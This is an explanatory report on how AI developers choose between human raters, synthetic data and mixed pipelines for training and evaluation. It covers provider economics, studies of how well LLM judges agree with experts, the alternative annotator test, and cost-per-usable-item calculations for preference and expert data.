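# Choosing between synthetic data, mixed pipelines and verified human raters for AI training and evaluation

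## The work, the three sources of data and the firms that choose between them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns most of its general knowledge from text on the internet. Its developer then trains it further on much smaller sets of examples and judgements made for the purpose, and tests it on tasks with trusted answers. People used to produce most of this purpose-made material. Models and ordinary computer programs can now produce much of it, usually faster and for less money, so the developer must decide for each piece of work whether to use people, machines or both.

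A data provider is a firm or in-house team that supplies such material. A rater is a person paid to write, label, compare or grade it, and a domain expert is a rater with tested or credentialed skill in a field such as medicine or law. In this report, rater verification means confirming who a rater is and that this person is doing the work, while checking means testing whether an item of data is correct.

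### The kinds of data work

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of the behaviour its developer wants. Each example pairs a request with a good answer, which practitioners call a golden output. Some examples also include a reasoning trace, in which the writer explains every step towards the answer as if a chatbot were thinking to itself.

Preference data consists of pairs of model responses, each pair labeled to show which response is better. Early versions of ChatGPT learned from such labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model can also supply the labels. A model that labels or grades outputs is called an LLM judge.

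A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or model uses to grade an answer. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) is a Chinese-language feature based on interviews with more than 30 data workers. It describes a project on which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for requests that current models fail, so raters also write "stumpers", requests designed to make the model fail.

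A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated workspace with tasks and a grader, in which a model learns by trial and error. The grader is often a program, test or model that scores attempts without a person. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, one of the large data providers, has the same parts but is meant for testing. Professionals in healthcare and finance built its 130 tasks, each of which starts from a brief request and runs in a sealed-off computing environment. The model passes a task only if the files it delivers meet every criterion of an expert's rubric.

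In red-teaming, people or models try to make a system behave harmfully so that its developer can find weaknesses before users do. Evaluation measures how good a model is without training it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of economically valuable work in 44 occupations, uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied from their own jobs.

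### One job by three routes

The route is the data source (human, synthetic or mixed) that a developer chooses for a task or a single item. For example, a developer who wants a model to give better answers to tax questions must choose one of these routes.

A developer that chooses the human route pays tax professionals to write the kinds of questions clients bring them, answer those questions, draw up rubrics and compare the model's attempts. For example, the data provider micro1 had tax professionals and certified public accountants write tasks that each present a complete taxpayer, with wage forms, investment statements and life events. The model has to prepare the federal return. The tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* is less like a textbook exercise, with 50 environments in which an AI agent must work through messy records and exercise professional judgement.

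Synthetic data means examples, labels or judgements that a model or a program produces instead of a person. Here a program could invent taxpayers with varying incomes, dependants and deductions, ordinary tax software could compute each return, and a language model could phrase the question as the taxpayer might. Using tax software for the calculations matters a great deal because language models have done them badly. In *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), leading models calculated fewer than a third of personal returns correctly, even though they had all the information they needed and the cases were simplified. They misused tax tables, miscalculated and misjudged eligibility. Models have improved since, but a developer who had let one of those models fill in the answers would have built a training set of mostly wrong returns, a failure that tax software would have avoided.

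A mixed pipeline has models produce most of the data while people seed, correct or check it. Tax professionals might write a few dozen starting cases, have a model turn them into thousands of variations, and then review a sample along with every case that depends on how the law is interpreted. Much of the labour goes into the rules that connect the models' work to the people's. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a project at Columbia University, encodes the tax law that applies to each field of a return and uses the encoding to construct reference returns. An earlier description, DAPLab's *TaxBench*, set a target of more than 500 rules for more than 50 taxpayer scenarios.

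Tax questions also involve several kinds of work. On Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a test of corporate tax research updated in September 2026, the best model scored 77.64% overall. The top score on numbers and calculations was 87.97%, but no model scored above 74% on preparing forms and filings or on working out which rulings take precedence. A developer could reasonably generate the calculation questions by machine and pay experts for the questions about precedence.

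### From crowd work to rubrics and environments

The earliest large market for this labour was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an anonymous marketplace launched in late 2005. "Requesters" posted small tasks, from surveys to content moderation and AI training, for approved workers to complete. Kauffman (2026), who did the work full time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had signed up at one point and that the work typically paid too little. The alternative was a large in-house team, which only companies such as Meta and Google could manage, according to the research firm Sacra. Scale AI built its business between those two options, using contractors to label images and other data at a price per item.

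Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. A worker-organiser said in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* that the service had been in decline for years as workers left for competing platforms.

Developers' demand had also shifted, from large, broad groups of people for simple labelling to linguists, scientists and people with doctorates. According to the feature by 科技迷M, the turn to rubrics followed because chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs, so a model can learn from its own failures. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies set out to create one by paying professionals in many fields to describe in detail what counts as doing the job well.

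Environments extend the same idea from a single answer to a whole working day. Mercor, another large data provider, uses a process it calls "world-building". A team of lawyers, bankers or consultants receives its own email accounts, calendars and chat, and role-plays a project, such as a fictional mining company weighing a move into data centres. The team produces a hundred or more documents, and a second team uses them to find tasks that a model working inside the simulated office fails. Some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in certain settings. In this example, people work at an earlier stage, building the workplace and writing its standards instead of grading each attempt.

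### Who chooses, and who sells

AI developers make most of these decisions, and they buy in three ways.

A managed-service firm recruits the raters, runs the project and delivers finished data. Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor largely work this way. Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors for customers that include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which builds RL environments.

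A self-serve panel gives customers direct access to people. One example is Prolific, which two Oxford doctoral students founded to find research participants. Customers write the task, set the pay and filter the pool by more than 300 attributes, either on a website or from their own software. Prolific has about 200,000 active participants and also offers managed projects for customers who want help.

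Developers also keep in-house teams of raters. In *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White told Asplund that even the biggest labs use outside raters for a second opinion or to reach groups of people they lack in-house, so the choice is "almost always both". Prolific sells access to outside raters, so she has an interest in saying this, but the size of the outside market supports her claim at least in part.

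The range of buyers may be widening. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which announces Mercor's $750 million funding round at a $20 billion valuation, pitches the firm's services to ordinary companies that want to adapt an open model to their own work. Such customers are a small part of Mercor's business for now.

### Revenue, and how much of it reaches raters

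Mercor has the best-documented figures. The Information, a technology news outlet, obtained financial documents showing that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, when revenue was therefore about $360 million. About 91% of the revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. If a few of those customers took the work in-house or automated it, most of Mercor's income would be at risk.

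Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, including the part passed on to raters. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds. That means about $410 million of the $614 million went to contractors and Mercor kept about $205 million. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030, as it grows and its mix of business changes. It can hardly reach those margins while two-thirds of its revenue goes to raters, so the forecast assumes either a bigger mark-up on human work or more sales of products and services that need less of it.

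Headlines often use a third measure, the annualized run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates a gross run rate of $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion at the end of October. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story from August, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That roughly fits the June estimate, since two-thirds of $2 billion is about $3.7 million a day. It also means that well under 1% of the "more than five million experts" Foody claims appear to be at work at any one time.

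Figures for Surge are rougher. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates $1.2 billion in annualized revenue in 2024, with about a dozen AI labs driving the growth. A Reuters report summarised in OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* put revenue above $1 billion that year, ahead of Scale. Moreau (2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025 in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, a profile in a lesser-known outlet. White warned that headline revenue in this industry tends to be gross. The totals are therefore a poor guide to which firm keeps more.

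### What the sellers say about synthetic data

Prolific sells access to people, and its executives say people will remain necessary. White does not see synthetic data as a threat to the business. "Synthetic data alone is not going to be enough," she told Asplund, because someone has to confirm that the generated data and the model trained on it are safe and good enough. She thinks synthetic data may even increase demand for human work, and she does not expect the need for human data to change for at least ten years.

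Enzo Blindow, the firm's vice-president for data and AI, says in The AI Report's podcast interview *Enzo Blindow, Prolific* (2026) that he is a "huge fan" of synthetic data for prototypes and for customers who need very large numbers of scenarios. He thinks its quality has a limit that human data can exceed, though more slowly and at greater expense. A developer can have one model check another's output and add several layers of such checks, but he argues that a person has to sample the results at some point. Raters then do less direct training and more spot-checking of the systems that generate the data. He expects each task to need less human data but total demand to rise, because AI agents are taking on more kinds of work that need checking.

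Other sellers hold the same view. According to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, Surge was founded on the idea that AI will need human involvement no matter how the research advances. Foody writes that AI is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it".

This evidence doesn't show whether human data makes a better model for a given task, which would take a controlled comparison. Blindow sells human data and gains nothing by conceding that the alternative is cheap, fast and often decent, so his concessions deserve more weight than his sales case. Mercor's purchase of Deeptune is informative for a similar reason. The company was telling investors that human experts remain irreplaceable in fields such as law, yet it bought a product that could reduce the need for human feedback elsewhere.

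### Quality, cost and time

Every choice of route trades three quantities against one another. One is quality, which covers both whether the items are correct and whether they improve the model or measure it accurately. A set of correct but easy tax returns may do neither. Providers estimate correctness with gold items, which are questions with known answers that they slip into a rater's work. A developer who needs a rule for deciding which items a model can handle must set and test that rule on a calibration set, a sample with trusted labels.

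The cost of human data includes the raters' pay and the provider's margin, while the cost of synthetic data includes computing. On every route, cost also includes the labour of writing instructions and checking the results. Time is the period from the request to usable data. Blindow says a broad survey on Prolific can return answers within five minutes, but finding very specialised experts takes days. White says managed services take weeks or months, while Surge AI, which runs one, advertises results in a week.

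Hiring more experts speeds up the work only up to a point. The tasks in Surge AI's benchmark take an expert between 13.6 and 16.6 hours on average, so one expert would need roughly 1,770 to 2,160 hours to complete all 130 once. Hiring 130 experts could cut that to a few days, but the number of paid hours would stay the same and all 130 people would have to be recruited and verified. A model can attempt all the tasks in parallel without any recruiting, but someone still has to establish which of its answers are right.

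## Sorting tasks by whether they need human judgement

A developer usually picks a route for a whole class of tasks, such as grading answers to tax questions, before looking at any single item. It can later send people the items on which a model's confidence is low. Firms that supply raters offer customers a simple rule for the first decision. Prolific advises them to automate work that has a "verifier", such as a simulator, a rubric or a model trained to score answers, and to use people once judgement becomes "subjective, cultural, or rare". *Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by employees of the data provider Toloka, likewise lists subjective evaluation and deep domain or cultural knowledge as hard for models. The rule is a reasonable start, but it groups together properties that can favour different choices, and recent measurements contradict part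 of it.

### Five properties of a task

Developers can most easily establish whether a program can check a task's answer, as it can with code or arithmetic. If so, a model can produce thousands of attempts and the program can discard the failures, so the developer needs few people. A rubric is a weaker check, because a person or a model still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion.

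In some tasks, the right answer is a fact about people. Judging whether a reply sounds rude is one such task, unlike checking a sum, where the answer doesn't depend on who reads it. A model that labels rudeness is predicting how people would react. Its predictions may be good, but the only way to find out is to compare them with real people's judgements.

The need for rare expertise can be a reason both for and against using a model. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, describes clinicians, lawyers and financial analysts as an "expensive, low-throughput resource". A model can reduce the cost, but because these experts are scarce, few people can notice when it is wrong. It often makes sense to have the experts label a calibration set instead of labelling in bulk. *Thomson* recommends closing gaps in the written instructions before the experts start, so that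 they don't waste time on different readings of the same rule.

The harm an undetected error does depends on how the data is used. A few wrong labels among 100,000 restaurant reviews do little harm to a model trained on all of them. The same error rate in a test used to decide whether a medical system is safe to release could hurt patients. Evaluation data therefore often justifies more human work than training data on the same subject.

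The last property is how far the task is from what current models do well. This distance can change with every new model, and a model's general reputation is a poor guide to it, so the developer has to measure it.

### How closely models agree with experts

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which a model and a person give the same label. It flatters the model when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

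κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In one healthcare study, raw agreement was 80% but κ was only 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. Krippendorff's alpha (α) also corrects for chance and works with any number of raters. A model's score also means little without knowing how well people agree with one another on the same task.

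In political science, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) took one classification task from each of 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a text uses moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts per task. Thirteen models and three PhD students labelled the texts using the same codebook, which contained written definitions and rules for each label. Two studies in other fields also compared human and LLM ratings. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), LLM judges and five experts scored the same attempts by models to discover laws. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts and two LLM judges rated emotional support written by models.

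| Source | Task and sample | Models with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Seven political tasks with higher human agreement, 100 texts each | α 0.47–0.64 | α 0.61 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Seven political tasks with lower human agreement, 100 texts each | α 0.29–0.44 | α 0.28 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Three scores for attempts at scientific discovery, five experts | κ 0.77–0.84 | κ 0.62–0.91 |
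| *What Users Cannot See* | Three scores for emotional support, 60 items, two experts | κ 0.63–0.72 | κ 0.40–0.80 |

The political results leave out Mistral 7B, an old, small model that did much worse. With that exception, models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the methods favoured the models in two ways. The PhD students had no training on the tasks and didn't discuss hard cases, so an experienced team would probably have agreed with each other more. The emotional-support study compared the models with the average of two experts, which reduces the effect of each expert's quirks.

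Low agreement can also come from bad instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their vaguer tasks, agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two weaker models did worse with the longer rules. A developer who sees people and models disagree should try clearer instructions before deciding the task needs human judgement. Hiring cheaper raters may not help either, since 165 crowd workers who applied the same codebooks to smaller samples agreed with the students less than recent models did.

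Even within medicine, agreement between LLM judges and experts can vary widely. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies. Thirteen reported raw agreement, which ranged from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%, and ten reported κ, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. Agreement was higher on narrow factual work, at 89% for 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays, than on mental-health counselling, at 73%. Small changes to a task also mattered, as Claude Opus 4.6 reached a κ of 0.78 when it validated medical concepts but only 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts.

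Two newer studies fit this pattern. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), eight trained raters and an LLM judge applied the same rubrics in English and Chinese and agreed on 95.37% of 3,864 items, though all the answers came from a single model and the figure does not correct for chance. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each marked 200 open-ended answers as correct or incorrect. With one outlier removed, the experts' κ with the LLM judge was 0.649. The experts concentrated on clinically important errors, while the judge's verdicts depended more on how closely an answer resembled the reference. Medicine is therefore too broad to sort as one class, and comparing a summary with a patient's record should count as a separate task from judging a counsellor's reply.

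### The alternative annotator test

None of these figures says how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three raters and usually between 50 and 100 items that all of them have labelled. The developer then takes these steps:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out. When the task asks for a number instead of a category, use the distance between the scores.
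2. Count the items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and call this proportion M. Count the items on which the person does at least as well as the model, and call this H. Ties count towards both.
3. Allow for the model's lower cost by subtracting a margin, ε, from the person's result. The model wins if M is greater than H − ε and a paired t-test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation.
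4. Repeat this for every rater, with a stricter standard of significance because several tests give chance several opportunities.
5. Divide the model's wins by the number of raters. The model passes if this winning rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose that three experts and a model label 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable. When the third expert is left out and compared with the model, the two tie on 70 replies, the model does better on 12 and the expert does better on 18. M, the share on which the model ties or does better, is 0.82, and H, the same share for the expert, is 0.88. If ε is 0.2, M has to exceed 0.68. It does, with a p-value of about 0.006, so the model wins against this expert despite doing slightly worse. If ε is 0.1, the threshold is 0.78. M is still higher, but the p-value is about 0.23, so the difference is not statistically significant and the model loses. To pass the test,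 the model needs to win against at least two of the three experts.

The test's result therefore depends heavily on ε. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, reasoning that a model saves more money when it replaces an expert. This makes the test most lenient for expert work, where mistakes can be most harmful. They also accept other values if the user can justify them, and stricter winning rates for high-stakes fields. A developer sorting clinical work should use both a lower ε and a stricter winning rate.

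Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With the best prompting, at least one model passed on nine of them. Results also varied within datasets. The models passed on colour when rating photographs of skin lesions, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. All the models passed on sensitivity when rating emotional support for queer teenagers, but all failed on four of the other nine qualities. The models were from 2024, so the individual results are out of date.

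A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), tests newer models and does not require the same people to label every item, a condition large projects rarely meet. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares agreement with and without the replacement over many random samples. The model passes if it is statistically clear that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if α among the people is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4, so α must fall by less than 0.04.

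They ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. The task mattered more than the model or the prompt. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed almost perfectly on it (α = 0.90), so high agreement among people does not mean that a model will agree with them. About 100 items were often enough to tell whether a model passed, which is less work than labelling a whole dataset.

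One dataset of small photographs also had independent correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

### Errors that raters and models share

Most tasks have no such independent labels, and both tests then treat the raters' collective answer as the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets a perfect score if it always gives the majority label, or the mean for numerical tasks. Suppose three generalists all accept a plausible but dangerous drug dose. A model that rejects the dose would score lower than one that accepts it. Models learn from what people write, so they are likely to share some of the raters' mistakes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect these shared mistakes. In their simulations,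 few inferior models passed when the raters and model shared a bias, but any model that passed would still have that bias in its labels.

A developer can create the same problem by accident. According to *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), raters who see a model's suggestions tend to adopt them, which reduces variation between raters and raises their apparent agreement. If those raters then label the calibration set, the developer is partly comparing the model with its own suggestions. Raters should therefore label the calibration set without seeing any model output.

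Another problem is that a mediocre model can beat weak raters. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass the test when α among people was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when α is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for developers who can afford only one trusted expert. The expert labels a subset, and the test measures whether the model or an ordinary rater comes closer to those labels. This can expose errors that the model and ordinary raters share, unless the expert makes them too.

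### Subjective tasks and the spread of opinion

Subjective tasks don't always need human raters, although the sellers' rule implies that they do. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Their six human raters agreed only moderately, with an α of 0.43 on the main sample. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2 were about as good as those trained on 3,800 human labels. When trained on nearly 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, they were better than the human-trained classifiers in three of four comparisons. The larger GPT-5.2 set cost $28, while the 3,800 human labels cost $316.

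The researchers had to split the task into two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. When asked for a single verdict, GPT-5.2 tended to flag any comment that combined the topic with a negative tone, and human raters had also agreed poorly. Even with two questions, the models flagged far too many comments about border control. Classifiers trained on the models' labels were also more confident when they were wrong, so a moderation team that reviews only low-confidence cases would miss more mistakes. The researchers still judged every classifier against human labels.

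A content filter needs a single decision for each comment, but other tasks require data on how opinion divides. On those tasks, a model can score well while losing that information. Suppose that 70% of people find each joke in a set acceptable and 30% find it offensive. Two people picked at random agree about a joke 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that calls every joke acceptable agrees with a randomly picked person 70% of the time, so it seems better than a typical rater even though its labels leave out the view of the 30%.

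Omar and colleagues recorded 71 passes on their test with the standard prompt, and in 49 of them adding the model raised agreement above the human level. This is useful when each item has one right answer, but if the aim is to study differences of opinion, the model may be hiding them. The researchers therefore offer a second version of the test that also fails a model for raising agreement too much. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports the same weakness in judgements of emotion, where models can match the usual label but not the spread of human answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that replacing people with LLM judges on contested subjects such as hate speech and politics risks losing disagreement that is itself informative.

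Using several different models may recover part of this information. On the clearer political tasks, Nakamura and colleagues found that two randomly chosen models disagreed about 7.5% of the time on texts where the three students were unanimous, and 25% of the time on texts that divided them. A panel of models can therefore help find divisive items, but it does not show how many people hold each view or who they are, which a developer would also need to know to build realistic simulated users.

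A subjective task doesn't always need human raters. A model can often supply one label per item if it passes a test that compares its labels with those of suitable people. When the developer needs the distribution of opinion, people have to supply it.

### Four tasks sorted by the five properties

The table applies the five properties to four common kinds of work. The entries are judgements about typical projects, so a particular project may differ.

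| | Unit-tested code | Clinical advice | Tone in a regional language | Safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check it? | Yes, as far as the tests reach | Only some facts | No | No |
| Is the answer a fact about people? | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, and partly a policy choice |
| How rare is the expertise? | Fairly common | Rare and expensive | Depends on the number of available speakers | Common, but the sample must cover many groups |
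| What does an undetected error cost? | Depends on where the code runs | Possibly a patient's health | Usually users' trust | Harm or needless refusals for many users |
| How far is it from models' strengths? | Close | Varies widely by task | Unknown until tested | Close for the majority view, farther for some groups |
| Starting route | Synthetic | Mixed | Human | Human to set the line, then mixed |

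Unit tests are small programs that check whether code gives the expected results. They make synthetic data practical, but people should review the tests themselves, because code can pass them all and still fail in a situation the tests don't cover. Unit tests also don't measure how easy the code is for a colleague to read, which is a separate task.

For clinical advice, a model can compare factual statements with the patient's record while clinicians judge whether the advice is appropriate. The developer needs several clinicians for the calibration set. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, an LLM judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%, so the measured agreement depends heavily on which reference the developer chooses. Statistical methods can correct for a judge's errors, but they also need trusted human labels.

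Evidence on tone in smaller languages is thinner. Oxford Languages, which sells human-curated language data, warns in *Human-curated vs AI-generated language data* that tone and register become flatter when models train repeatedly on synthetic text, and that languages with less human-written material, such as Welsh and Yoruba, deteriorate faster. The explanation is plausible, but it does not measure how well a current model judges tone in Welsh. The TikTok result does not show this either, because it concerns German, which has far more text for models to learn from. A developer should begin with native speakers and use their labels to test whether a model can take over some of the work. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language in English, recommends validating models case by case for subjective tasks and lists as a weakness that all its own raters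 were non-native speakers.

A safety threshold separates replies a model may give from those it should refuse. Prolific argues that a small team and a real population will set it in different places, and independent evidence partly supports this. Omar and colleagues used a set of conversations labelled for safety by raters from 13 overlapping demographic groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed the test when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx raters. A developer could let a model apply a threshold set by a broad sample of people, but it should run the test separately for each group whose judgement the threshold is supposed to reflect.

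## What human and synthetic data cost, and what a fixed budget buys

For many tasks, more than one method can produce good enough data, so the developer has to compare costs. The price of a single draft is a poor measure because it excludes the cost of review. A model can write a draft for a cent, but if an expert has to read ten drafts to find a good one, nearly all the money pays for the expert's time.

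### The cost of a usable item

A fair comparison counts only usable items, meaning those that pass the developer's checks:

cost per usable item = (production + checking) / acceptance rate + (set-up + delay) / number of usable items

Production is the cost of having a model or a person make one draft, and checking is the cost of examining it. The acceptance rate is the share of drafts that pass, so dividing by it includes the cost of rejected drafts in the cost of each accepted one. Set-up covers work done once per batch, such as writing instructions, building software and labelling a calibration set. Delay is the number of days the project waits multiplied by the cost per day.

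Suppose a model drafts accounting problems for $0.01 each, and an expert who earns $60 an hour spends two minutes checking each one. Each checked draft costs $2.01. If the expert accepts half of them, an accepted problem costs $4.02. If the expert accepts one in ten, it costs $20.10. The same expert could write a problem from scratch in twenty minutes for $20, so the model saves about 80% when half the drafts are accepted and nothing when one in ten is.

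Experts make mistakes too, so their work also needs checking. If a colleague spends two minutes checking each hand-written problem and accepts 90% of them, the cost per accepted human-written problem rises to $24.44. The model is then cheaper if the expert accepts more than about 8% of its drafts.

The expert can also correct a bad draft instead of discarding it. If a correction takes six minutes and costs $6, and the expert corrects every failure, the average cost per item is $5.01 when half the drafts are good and $7.41 when one in ten is. Correcting is cheaper whenever a correction costs less than producing an accepted item by discarding failures. In this example, that is true at 10% acceptance but not at 50%.

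A low acceptance rate also raises the share of accepted items that are wrong, which the formula leaves out, because checkers miss some bad drafts. If an expert accepts every good draft and 5% of the bad ones, about 5% of accepted items are wrong when half the drafts are good, and 31% are wrong when only one in ten is good.

The set-up cost per item falls as the batch grows. A pipeline that costs $5,000 to build adds $5 to each of 1,000 items but only five cents to each of 100,000. At the 50% acceptance rate above, using the model saves about $16 per item compared with writing by hand. The pipeline therefore pays for itself after roughly 313 items, and a developer who needs only 100 should probably hire the expert to write them.

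### Recruitment, turnaround and rework

Time should be estimated separately from cost, since the cheapest route isn't always the fastest. Prolific's executives say recruitment can take anywhere from minutes for a general survey to days for rare specialists. Screening also removes some recruits. Hakimi and colleagues hired eight German speakers for their study of TikTok comments and kept six after a qualification test.

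Each of the six raters spent 20 minutes on the test, an hour on a pilot and three hours on the main round, so all 5,000 comments took 26 paid hours. When the work is this simple, finding and testing the raters can easily take longer than the labelling.

For expert work, the hours add up. If experts accept 50% of a model's draft accounting problems, getting 1,000 accepted problems takes 2,000 two-minute checks, or 67 hours. If they accept 10%, it takes 10,000 checks and 333 hours, the same as writing all 1,000 by hand. A model that weak saves the developer no money or expert time, even though it produces drafts almost instantly.

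Redoing rejected work then lengthens the schedule. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) describe collecting recordings of crowdworkers completing tasks on websites to train an AI agent. A person reviewed every recording, and those that failed had to be revised or collected again. If 80% of items pass each round and a round takes three days, a batch of 1,000 yields 800 usable items after three days and 992 after nine. A model can replace its failed items within minutes, but the replacements still need checking.

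To price delay, the developer has to estimate what each day of waiting costs the project. If a day costs $1,000 and the human route takes 15 days longer, the delay adds $15 per item for a set of 1,000 items, nearly as much as the expert's pay in the example. For a set of 100,000 items, the same delay adds 15 cents per item.

### What published prices include

Researchers calculate unit prices in different ways, so the figures need careful interpretation. The human part of the TikTok study cost $416, a quarter of which was Prolific's platform fee. The raters earned £9 an hour. Hakimi and colleagues divide the total by 5,000 comments to get 8.3 cents each, or $316 for the 3,800 human training labels.

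But the raters labelled each training comment once and each of the 1,200 test comments three or six times. The average cost was about 5.1 cents per judgement, or $194 for the training labels and $222 for the test labels. GPT-5.2 was still far cheaper, at about a tenth of a cent per label. However, the developer would need the human test labels whether people or GPT-5.2 labelled the training data, and those test labels cost about eight times as much as having GPT-5.2 label the entire pool of nearly 26,000 comments.

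Preference data costs more because raters have to read whole conversations. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) prices a human preference pair at $1.30, based on a 2022 red-teaming project whose organisers spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. That price covers only the workers' pay, so a provider that kept a third of its revenue, as Mercor recently did, would have to charge about $1.95.

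The synthetic pairs cost $0.0102 each for conversations and $0.0194 each for summaries. For conversations, generating 214,528 drafts cost $15.56, and having a second model choose the better reply in each pair cost $1,052.67, nearly 99% of the total. Filtering and removing ties left 105,128 usable pairs.

The judging was expensive because the second model voted 32 times on every pair. On average, 91.9% of the votes matched the majority, so a single vote would have produced the same label for about 92% of pairs and cost roughly $33. The extra votes made the labels more reliable for the other 8%. The price of synthetic data therefore depends heavily on how much judging a developer pays for, even when no human is involved.

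### Equal budgets for preference data

Most comparisons give the model the same number of human and synthetic examples. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave each source the same amount of money. They worked with three small open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and two tasks, answering requests helpfully and summarising Reddit posts. The experiment had four steps:

1. A small Llama model took on randomly chosen personas and wrote conversations or posts, with two candidate replies or summaries for each.
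2. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, picked the better candidate by majority vote.
3. Each of the three models learned to imitate the preferred candidates. It then went through direct preference optimization, a form of training that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Other copies of the model went through the same training on human preference data.
4. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 new requests. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

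At these prices, the same money buys very different amounts of data:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic conversation pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, and Olmo got worse. Its win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, while the share of replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers recommend tracking this share as an inexpensive way to detect when more data may be doing harm.

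By contrast, models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons by human raters who followed explicit guidelines, barely improved at budgets up to $1,000. Human data did not beat synthetic data at any budget where both were available. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

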